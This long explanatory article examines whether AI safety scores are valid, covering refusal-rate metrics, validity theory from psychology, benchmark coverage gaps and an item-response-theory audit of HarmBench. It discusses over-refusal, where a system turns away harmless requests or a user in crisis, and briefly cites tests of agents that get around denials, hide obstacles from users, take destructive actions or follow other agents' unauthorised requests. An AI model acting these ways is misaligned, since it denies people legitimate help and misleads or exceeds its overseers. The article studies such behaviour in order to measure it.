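# Can one metric show that an AI system is safe? Validity, specification and omitted variables in safety evaluation

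## What does a safety score measure, and what is claimed from it?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. Testers give the system a set of prompts or tasks, record its responses and summarise them as a number, such as the share of harmful requests it refused. A metric is the rule that turns the responses into that number. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare systems.

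Decisions depend on these scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by their systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations. If a benchmark doesn't measure the risk, a classification based on it means little. Psychologists have argued over the same problem since the early twentieth century, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Researchers who study AI evaluation have borrowed much of their vocabulary from psychology.

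### From the idea of safety to a percentage

Suppose a company runs a refusal test to find out whether its chat assistant is safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels between a concept such as safety and a reported number. The paper is about attack success rates (the share of adversarial attempts that produced unwanted behaviour), but the scheme fits a refusal test just as well.

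At the top is the background concept, which here is "safety" as people ordinarily use the word. It is loose, so one person may have in mind an assistant that won't help a bomb-maker, while another thinks of one that gives no dangerous medical advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives "harmlessness" as an example of a target with a contested definition. A construct is a property like this, which a score is meant to reflect but nobody can observe directly.

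The second level is a precise definition. The company might write that the assistant gives no usable help when an ordinary user sends a request that breaks the company's usage policy, in a single message and under the default settings. This definition specifies what counts as a failure, which requests matter and under what conditions. It also specifies the estimand, which is the exact quantity the test is meant to estimate for a stated population under stated conditions. Here the estimand is the probability that the assistant gives no usable help with a request picked at random from all the policy-breaking requests that ordinary users would send.

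The third level is the test. The company can't send every such request, so its staff write 200 of them. It also has no infallible way to tell whether a response is safe, so it appoints a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as safe. The company then fixes the settings, such as the hidden instructions that precede each conversation and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The fourth level is the score. The company runs the test, the judge counts 184 refusals, and the metric gives 184/200, or 92%.

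A little notation shows where things can go wrong. Let P be a request and R the assistant's response. Write s(R; P) = 1 if the response really meets the definition, and J(R; P) = 1 if the judge counts it as meeting the definition. Then:

- the estimand is the probability that s(R; P) = 1 when P comes from the whole population of requests;
- the score is the average of J(R; P) over the 200 requests that the staff wrote.

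So 200 requests stand in for a population and J stands in for s, and either can be a poor substitute. The staff may write cruder requests than real users send. A judge that counts refusals will sometimes disagree with a definition based on usable help, because an assistant can refuse in its first sentence and explain the procedure in its third.

Neither formula addresses the step from the first level to the second. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly definition that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a judge could apply it without error, yet the score would have nothing to do with safety. The company's definition is far better, but it covers only replies to harmful requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question whether refusal should stand for safety at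 all.

### Three claims from one number

The company can make three kinds of claim from its 92% score. The descriptive claim is that the assistant refused 184 of these 200 requests, by this judge's count. The inferential claim is that the assistant refuses about 92% of policy-breaking requests in general. The evaluative claim is that the assistant is safe. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, partly because the same figure appears in all three.

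Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a hypothetical medical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on the new one are alive. Among these patients, the survival rate was certainly higher on the new treatment. The claim that the new treatment improves survival generalises to patients outside the trial, so it requires at least a statistical test showing that chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

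Calling the new treatment *superior* requires still more evidence. It may have bad side effects or cost so much that few patients can get it, and three-year survival may be the wrong outcome to judge it by. A larger trial would not resolve these doubts, because they concern whether the estimand captures what "superior" means.

The trial also shows why two estimands must match to be compared. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, no sample size would have made the comparison valid. Medical researchers are unlikely to make that mistake, but it's easier to make in AI testing, because a refusal rate from one try per request looks the same in print as one from ten tries.

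The usual 95% interval around the assistant's score runs from about 88% to 96%, but the formula assumes that the requests were drawn at random from what users send. The company's staff made up the 200 requests, so the interval gives no guidance about how the assistant will handle users' requests. The same score on a random sample, graded by a judge that made no errors, would have been decent support for the inferential claim. The evaluative claim needs the inferential one and a good deal more, because an assistant that reliably refuses harmful requests might also refuse harmless ones that resemble them (over-refusal), which is something like a side effect.

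Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which cannot, and they ask for stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. In their example, a tester counts a language model's harmful outputs in high-stakes medical advice. The count supports a judgement about the model's safety in that domain. Whether it also supports calling the model trustworthy or ready for release depends on whether the test captured the range of possible harms and fits the relevant medical standards.

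*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology in which the gap between what a test measures and what is claimed from it is larger than it looks. Testers plant errors in published laboratory protocols and find that a model can spot them. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. The two skills may overlap, but that has to be shown. Batalis notes that a well-run evaluation can still be informative about what it measured, even when it doesn't support the broader claim drawn from it.

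### Reliability, validity and the evidence for each

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. A score can be reliable without having construct validity. Suppose the company's judge is a short program that searches each response for the phrase "I can't help with that". With the model's randomness switched off, the test gives 92% on every run. If some of those responses open with the phrase and then give the instructions anyway, the score is wrong by the same amount each time.

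More data won't correct a systematic error in a safety score. Testing 20,000 requests instead of 200 makes the confidence interval much narrower, but it still centers on the wrong value. A score can also fail because it is unstable. If it jumps from 70% to 95% between identical runs, it is mostly noise and can't serve as a measure of anything.

Testers can check reliability by running the test again, but no single check can establish validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. The questions in the table follow the scheme of Salaudeen and colleagues, and the examples apply them to the company's refusal test.

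| Kind of evidence | Question | Safety example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the items cover all the relevant cases? | A set of harmful requests with nothing about self-harm leaves out part of what the company means by harm. |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a standard that people already trust, now or later? | Assistants with higher refusal rates should produce fewer confirmed cases of misuse after release. |
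| Convergent | Does the score go along with other measures of the same construct? | Assistants that do well on this test should also do well on another team's test of harmful requests. |
| Discriminant | Does the score stay apart from measures of other things? | The refusal rate should not simply follow how often an assistant declines harmless questions. |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | An assistant that refuses a request in English should refuse it in Swahili too. |

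Criterion evidence is predictive when the trusted outcome is observed later than the safety score, as with misuse after release, and concurrent when testers collect both at about the same time, for example by having experts review the assistant in the same week as the test.

The criterion row may well be the strongest of these where a good criterion exists, but one is hard to find for safety. Confirmed misuse is a poor record of actual misuse because many misusers are never detected. Expert opinion is itself a measurement that would need to be validated. Psychologists ran into the same problem, and the modern idea of validity came out of their attempts to get around it.

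### How the idea of validity developed

In the first decades of mental testing, psychologists cared mainly about prediction, and a common view was that a test was valid for whatever it predicted. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013), a review of the debate, explains that the weakness of this view is an infinite regress. Validating a test against a criterion assumes that the criterion is valid, and checking that criterion requires another one, which must be checked in turn.

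*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) keeps predictive, concurrent and content validity, and adds construct validity for cases where no criterion and no agreed body of content fully defines the quality of interest. Its main example is an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but not to conclude that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X could equally measure academic ambition.

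So the investigator looks for the correlations expected if X measures anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think while receiving painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The investigator also looks for the correlations expected if X measures ambition, such as those with social class and career aims, and finds almost none. It is therefore fairly safe to drop ambition as the explanation. In the table's terms, the first results are convergent evidence and the second are discriminant evidence.

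Cronbach and Meehl also explain why constructs are useful even when correlations are available. A counsellor has to forecast how people will behave in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation, and that requires a general idea of what the test measures. Similarly, a refusal rate may predict well enough how the assistant will treat more requests of the kind in the test, but applying it to requests that nobody has thought of yet relies on a construct, even if the evaluator doesn't call it one.

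Forty years later the psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the separate kinds of validity into one. He treated content and criterion evidence as evidence about what a score means, and argued that validity belongs to that meaning and to the actions people take on it, not to the test itself. The two threats to validity he named are construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a wordy mathematics exam lowers the scores of poor readers. A refusal test can have both problems, since it may omit self-harm and may give inflated scores to assistants that have learned to refuse when they see the word "bomb". Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence for validity, which became the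 most disputed part of his account.

Critics complained that the unified view gave test developers no idea where to begin or when to stop. Michael Kane's argument-based approach, as Hathcoat describes it, addresses this by having the tester write down every inference that leads from the score to the conclusion, then look for evidence on each. Bolder conclusions need more evidence. Modest evidence may be enough to use twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing as a measure of what students learned in a course, but a university needs much stronger evidence to use them to place students in programmes.

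In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this line of development. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. They argued that researchers should establish validity by studying how the attribute produces the responses, not by correlating the scores with other measures.

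Borsboom and his co-authors disagree with Messick and Kane about what validity is. In Hathcoat's account, Borsboom and his co-authors treat validity as a property that a test either has or lacks, and a test could have it before anyone had gathered any evidence. Messick and Kane apply validity to interpretations of scores, which evidence supports to a greater or lesser degree. Kane leaves open whether the attribute being measured exists, and a proposed use of scores may not need it to. The two sides also disagree about whether the consequences of using a test bear on validity. Suppose companies train their assistants on a refusal benchmark until the assistants start turning away people with ordinary medical questions. Messick would ask whether a gap in the test had caused this, and would treat the answer as relevant to validity. Borsboom and his co-authors would call it a bad result of using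 the test, but would not count it against the test's validity.

According to Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, comes closest to an official definition, and it ties validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Most work on AI evaluation follows this approach. Salaudeen and colleagues do so explicitly, though they keep the kinds of validity separate where Messick merged them. Bean and colleagues likewise treat construct validity as a matter of how much evidence a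 score provides for a claim.

The causal view is still useful for interpreting safety scores. "The assistant refused 92% of these requests" describes behavior without implying anything about what goes on inside the assistant, while "The assistant is harmless" sounds like a claim about a disposition that produces the refusals. If a separate filter produced them by matching keywords, the 92% figure would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim that the assistant is harmless.

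### Two senses of "specification"

The word "specification" has two technical meanings in this subject, and problems with each call for different remedies. A test specification is the set of choices that determine how a number is produced: the items, the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for averaging. Several specifications may be equally reasonable. If the company allows each user five attempts instead of one, it changes the estimand and will probably report a different percentage, but it has not made a mistake.

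In statistics, specification means the form of a model: which variables it includes and how they combine. Suppose an analyst collects refusal rates for thirty AI models and asks whether larger models refuse more. The simplest approach is to fit a straight line,

refusal rate = a + b × size + error,

and read the answer off b. This model is misspecified if refusal rises with size and then levels off, because a straight line has the wrong shape. It is also misspecified if the larger models more often run behind a filter that blocks harmful prompts. The filter is then an omitted variable, a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the things compared, and b absorbs its effect and passes it off as an effect of size. A close fit to the data doesn't rule this out. Hathcoat raises the same problem for the models that psychologists fit to test scores, where a rival model may account for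 the same observations equally well.

Changing a test specification changes the scores, whereas changing a statistical specification changes only what the analyst concludes from them. Publishing every prompt and setting therefore doesn't correct an analysis that left out the filter, and adding the filter to the analysis doesn't make the thirty refusal rates comparable if they came from thirty different tests.

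## Does the metric cover what people mean by safety?

The company's refusal test contains only policy-breaking requests, so an assistant could score 92% on it and still tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine or delete files nobody asked it to touch.

An evaluator judges how much of safety a test covers by looking at which harms the items include, who the imagined users are, what languages they write in and what form the interaction takes.

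### What safety tests sample and what they leave out

Two public rankings with "safety" in their names cover quite different harms. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks and tested 24 language models on violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The Safety Index, launched by the ranking firm Artificial Analysis in *Toward a safer future* (2026), also combines five evaluations, but its headings are offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some of the underlying prompts may overlap, but the two rankings share no headings. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and its developer could truthfully report either as a safety result.

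Artificial Analysis chose its harms because almost everyone condemns them and they have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where a lot depends on context. This is a sensible way to build a score that few people will dispute, but it means the index doesn't measure the harms people disagree about, which make up a good part of the debate over safe AI.

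A test category can also leave out part of the harm it names. In The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against violent extremism online, describes this problem in tests for terrorism. Much of the earlier work dealt with operational help, such as planning attacks, producing propaganda or developing weapons. Her team wanted to know how chatbots affect the motivation of someone who is still being drawn towards violence, so it built a separate benchmark and tested 11 chatbots on it. An assistant that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions might still encourage the grievance that leads someone towards violence.

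A safety verdict on a product can depend on which users the evaluators consider. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, with teenagers in mind. It found that Claude offers crisis resources when users show signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but concluded that Claude is not safe or reliable for teenagers who want mental-health advice or emotional support. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but users report their own age, so a test that covers only adult users leaves out teenagers who may be using it.

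A safety test needs more than translation to work in another language. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers applying for its grants, points out that slang, coded terms, cultural norms and crisis services differ between regions. This means that both the user's message and the best reply change too. If testers translate an English self-harm test into Swahili but keep the English marking scheme, they may give full marks to a reply that refers someone in Kenya to an American phone line.

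The form of interaction matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents get around explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In most of these cases the user's request is ordinary and contains nothing harmful to refuse, so a refusal test can't detect the problem.

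### How common the gaps are

Bean and colleagues studied how well language-model benchmarks in general define and sample what they are meant to test. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. Twenty-nine experts read those 522, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

Bean and colleagues found that 21.8% of the papers did not define what they measured. Among those that did, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers contest. So only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured.

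Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. They relied entirely on easily available datasets in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. The review illustrates the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers. Safety testers run a similar risk if they reuse old adversarial prompts that developers have already trained their models to refuse.

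Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not judge whether chance could explain a difference between two models.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also describe language-model benchmarks as a whole, and only 8.1% of those benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment, the category closest to safety.

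Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each one by the kind of risk it covers, how it quantifies that risk, and how the resulting number is linked to harm in the world. They classified the kind of risk using the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

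By this scheme, 170 benchmarks test risks that people already know and understand, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of harmful prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for instance by rewriting prompts automatically until one gets through. Five deal with problems that machine-learning researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom treat as safety problems, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

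| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 |
| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 |

Yu and colleagues caution that their counts come from manual coding and show trends, not exact quantities. It is reasonable for a single benchmark to test a known risk, just as it is reasonable for car makers to run crash tests for known kinds of collision. The concern is with the collection as a whole, because if four in five benchmarks test familiar risks, a model can pass many of them without anyone having looked for unfamiliar ones.

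Yu and colleagues also argue that a safety score is usually a proxy of a proxy. People care about harm in the world. Testers substitute a set of prompts or scenarios for that harm, then substitute a number for the model's behaviour in those scenarios. Because of either substitution, a better score may not mean less harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users don't necessarily see half as much harmful material, because nobody has established how that scale relates to what users experience.

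One of their proposed repairs is to weight each failure rate by how often the topic comes up:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with category frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and such requests made up about 0.05% of real queries. That gives roughly 1 harmful reply per 100,000 queries. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8% and the share of queries 5.93%, which gives about 900 per 100,000. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, and a much higher one for violence, than its own formula produces.)

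An unweighted average of refusal rates would count the two categories equally, although their estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The weighted figure is still a rough guide. It depends on the model responding to real requests as it does to test requests, and it measures exposure rather than harm, even though one bad reply to a suicidal user may do more harm than hundreds of unwanted sexual stories.

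### Refusal rate as a stand-in for safety

Refusal rates are popular because refusals are easy to count. Suppose testers send each of two systems 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. System A refuses all 200, while System B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
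| Requests handled correctly, counting only the choice to answer or refuse | 100 of 200 | 191 of 200 |

If the testers report only how often each system refuses harmful requests, A ranks first, with 100% to B's 95%. But A might be a program that gives the same refusal to every request. Artificial Analysis says it includes harmless requests in its index because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

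Adding the over-refusal rate exposes A at once, because it turns away every harmless request while B turns away 4%. It doesn't settle which system should rank higher, though. A is still better at refusing harmful requests, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose the testers combine the two rates into one score, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

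score = w × (% of harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (% of harmless requests answered).

A scores 100w, and B scores 95w + 96(1 − w), or 96 − w. A scores higher only when w is greater than 96/101, or about 0.95. To choose such a weight, the testers would have to think that answering a harmful request is more than 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Artificial Analysis uses this kind of weighted average and gives refusals the larger weight because it considers the harms covered to be so serious.

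The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests for convenience, but real traffic is unlikely to have that mix. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that both systems behave as they did in the test. Out of 100,000 requests, A refuses all 99,900 harmless ones, while B refuses 3,996 of them and answers 5 harmful ones. Most people would choose B if those five requests were for insults. If they were for a working nerve-agent recipe, B might be unfit for release, and nobody could tell that from either percentage.

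The test leaves much else unmeasured. Some of B's answers to the 96 harmless requests may have been dangerously wrong, and B may have given in when users repeated the 95 harmful requests it had refused. The test also has no ambiguous requests, such as a question about lock-picking that could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their house. Anthropic reports separate tests for violating, benign and ambiguous requests in the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for one of its Claude models, and further tests for longer conversations and self-harm.

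Developers have reason to watch both error rates, since training that lowers one can raise the other. Anthropic describes this tension in a post on AI harms and says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Falls from 20% to 11% and from 2% to 1.1% are both 45% reductions, but users would notice only the first.

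### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The post defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including the severity of that harm. This definition covers well-meant requests that carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The best response to such requests is usually a careful and correct answer, so a refusal rate is the wrong metric for them.

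Self-harm is the post's main example of refusal going wrong. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a refusal test. But Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises the post's argument that a person with suicidal thoughts may need empathy and guidance towards human support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that declining to engage with a user in crisis is itself a failure. In the hypothetical comparison above, system A would have failed every such user while gaining a point for each refusal.

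Anthropic takes a similar view of biology and cybersecurity, where people can ask the same question for a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It wants models to help with the legitimate part and withhold the operational details that would enable misuse. Testers therefore have to grade the content of a reply, and they should measure harmful compliance and needless refusal together.

The case for multi-turn tests is that people often extract harmful material gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In the post's example, which Business Standard recounts, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, and the intention to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole conversation, so a test made up of single prompts would miss it.

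Anthropic recommends that one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Under this rule, a model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would pass 98% of single-turn tests but only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of ten-turn conversations, if the turns were independent. In real conversations they aren't, since a persistent user builds on each concession, so the gap could be larger or smaller. Either way, pass rates from conversations of different lengths aren't comparable.

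Anthropic had already reported results of this kind for self-harm. Its post on protecting users' wellbeing gave the share of multi-turn scenarios in which its models responded appropriately: 56% for Claude Opus 4.1, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 86% for Opus 4.5. These figures are closer to what people mean by safety than a refusal rate would be, because a model can't score well by refusing everything. They are also harder to produce. Almost anyone can recognise a refusal, but deciding whether a reply to a suicidal person is appropriate takes clinical judgement. Two experts may disagree, so a metric that covers more of what people mean by safety can be less reliable.

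The guide to wellbeing evaluations describes simulated users as useful but imperfect. It recommends that researchers say how the simulation may differ from real behaviour and, where possible, check it against real use. It also recommends including cases of different severity and reporting the results for each level, which would show whether B's five failures were insults or instructions for making weapons.

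The November post recommends that measurement specialists work with experts in the relevant harm, such as psychologists or biologists, who know what a realistic case looks like and what a good response would be. It also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a change, such as a new round of training, altered that behaviour. According to Ryan, the company's three priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before they test, to check AI graders against human judgement and to report uncertainty. The first bears most directly on coverage, because a team that defines safety after seeing the results can choose a definition that the model satisfies.

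### Is a narrow metric enough for a narrow claim?

No test covers everything, and a test of single-turn requests about weapons is sound if the developer claims only that the model refuses such requests. This is consistent with Batalis's recommendation to ask what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Narrow tests also let testers define the correct response precisely and give them a better idea of what to fix when a score drops.

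A bad result on a narrow test can be evidence against a broad claim of safety. If a model gives out usable weapons instructions in a test, that is reason enough to doubt that it is safe, without measuring its bias or how it talks to patients. A good result on that test is weaker evidence about safety overall, because the test doesn't measure those other properties.

Developers and evaluators often make claims broader than their tests support. The developers of only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review state which risks they leave out. Readers of the other 138 have to work out the limits themselves, and most will have little to go on except the benchmark's name. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to define the scope of what they measure, acknowledge what they exclude and measure any sub-components separately.

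Artificial Analysis follows much of this advice. In its launch article, the company says which harms the index covers, which it omits and why, and calls this version a starting point. But the product is called a Safety Index, and a buyer who looks only at the ranking may assume the top model is the safest overall, including on privacy and manipulation, which the index doesn't test.

Anthropic's publications make both narrow and broad claims about safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports on several areas of risk separately, and describes Mythos 5.1's results on the company's standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5. This narrow reporting allows for a model improving in one respect and getting worse in another. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for the earlier pair, introduces Fable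 5 as a model that the company has made safe for general use.

"Safe for general use" is a claim about a whole product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but on some topics Fable 5's safeguards pass the user's query to a different model. The announcement says that the safeguards will sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers as well as mistaken ones, and it is a share of all sessions rather than of harmless requests, so it isn't an over-refusal rate.

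Sometimes readers can't even tell what the narrow claim is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological-risk tests that developers described in their model cards. It could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic grading, because outsiders could usually read some of the questions. Developers had published too little about the other kinds of test for readers to know what the results meant.

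Testers need to put a narrow claim next to the number, stating what they tested. For system B, they could write that it refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones, each sent as a single message, and then name the topics and languages they used. A hospital choosing an assistant for its patients would then see that it needs other evidence.

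## Does one score measure one thing?

HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests that testers send to language models. Of its 398 requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and the other 298 ask for help with things like phishing, chemical weapons and harassment. Suppose one model reproduces the copyrighted text all 100 times but refuses everything else, while a second model refuses every copyright request but helps with 100 of the others. Both models pass 298 of the 398 items and score 75%.

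Someone who reads the 75% as the strength of a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, would conclude that the two models are equally cautious. These models are invented, but researchers can check whether real ones differ in this way. A benchmark run produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and the pattern of passes and failures in that table is evidence about how many traits contribute to the score.

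### A statistical model of passing and failing

Suppose model K passes items 1, 2 and 3, model L passes 1 and 2, and model M passes only 1. A single trait can explain these results, with K as the strongest model and item 3 as the hardest item. Now suppose K passes items 1 and 2 and fails 3 and 4, while L does the opposite. Items 3 and 4 are harder than 1 and 2 for K but easier for L, so no ordering of the items by difficulty fits both models. One such reversal could be luck, because language models answer with some randomness. Researchers therefore need a way to estimate how many reversals to expect if the items measure a single trait.

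Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, provides one. Its two-parameter model is

P(pass) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- θ (theta) is the model's position on the unobserved trait, here its tendency to refuse. Analysts usually fix the scale so that the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty: the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of passing.
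- a is the item's discrimination: how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ goes past b.

A request for a phishing email disguised as part of a short story might have b = 1 and a = 2. For an average model (θ = 0), a(θ − b) = 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, which gives a 12% chance of passing. At θ = 1 the chance is 50%, and at θ = 2 it is 88%. If a were 0.5 instead, the same three models would pass with probabilities of 38%, 50% and 62%, so testers would learn much less from the item about which model is more cautious.

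A computer estimates every a, b and θ together by searching for values that make the observed passes and failures probable, so nobody has to supply the difficulties in advance. The estimates can also expose faulty items. If stronger models fail an item more often than weaker ones, its answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more elaborate version of the formula to look for this pattern in seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. According to a separate review by language models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels, not counting questions with no clear best answer. A refusal test could have the same fault if its creators labelled a harmless request "harmful".

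The two-parameter model gives each AI model only one θ, so it assumes a single trait. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and found that θ ranked the AI models almost exactly as their raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This agreement doesn't confirm the assumption, because θ and the raw score both summarize the same responses in one number and would probably agree even if those responses depended on two traits. To test the assumption, researchers have to fit another version that gives each AI model several θs, and compare how well the two versions predict responses that weren't used to fit them.

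### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using results from the HELM Safety leaderboard, which then had complete data for 81 models. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure what they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-breaking requests. Three of the four were saturated, meaning nearly every model passed nearly every item. Their average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, which left little variation to analyse.

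That left HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67. Two language models had graded each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. The 398 usable items were of three types: 199 direct requests, 99 "contextual" requests that come with a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The researchers fitted each statistical model to four-fifths of the responses and checked its predictions against the rest, then repeated this with four more random splits.

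They measured the errors with log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.693.

| Statistical model | Number of traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-parameter (the same a for every item) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
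| Two-parameter, any item may depend on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one trait for each item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one trait for each harm category | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 figure makes the case against a single trait look stronger than it is. The one-parameter model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. By the reported fit statistics, it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the estimation went wrong.

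The fairer comparison is between the best one-trait model, at 0.322, and the three-trait model, at 0.258. This means that the one-trait model typically gave a probability of about 72% to what happened, and the three-trait model about 77%. The three-trait model did better in all five splits and had fewer quantities to estimate, so its advantage doesn't come from extra flexibility. The number of traits is less clear, since seven traits predicted about as well as three, and the models without named traits did about equally well with anything from two to ten.

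Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The estimated traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising and declining a harmful request. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, also found that HarmBench's direct and contextual questions were closely related to a general safety dimension, while its copyright questions were much less so.

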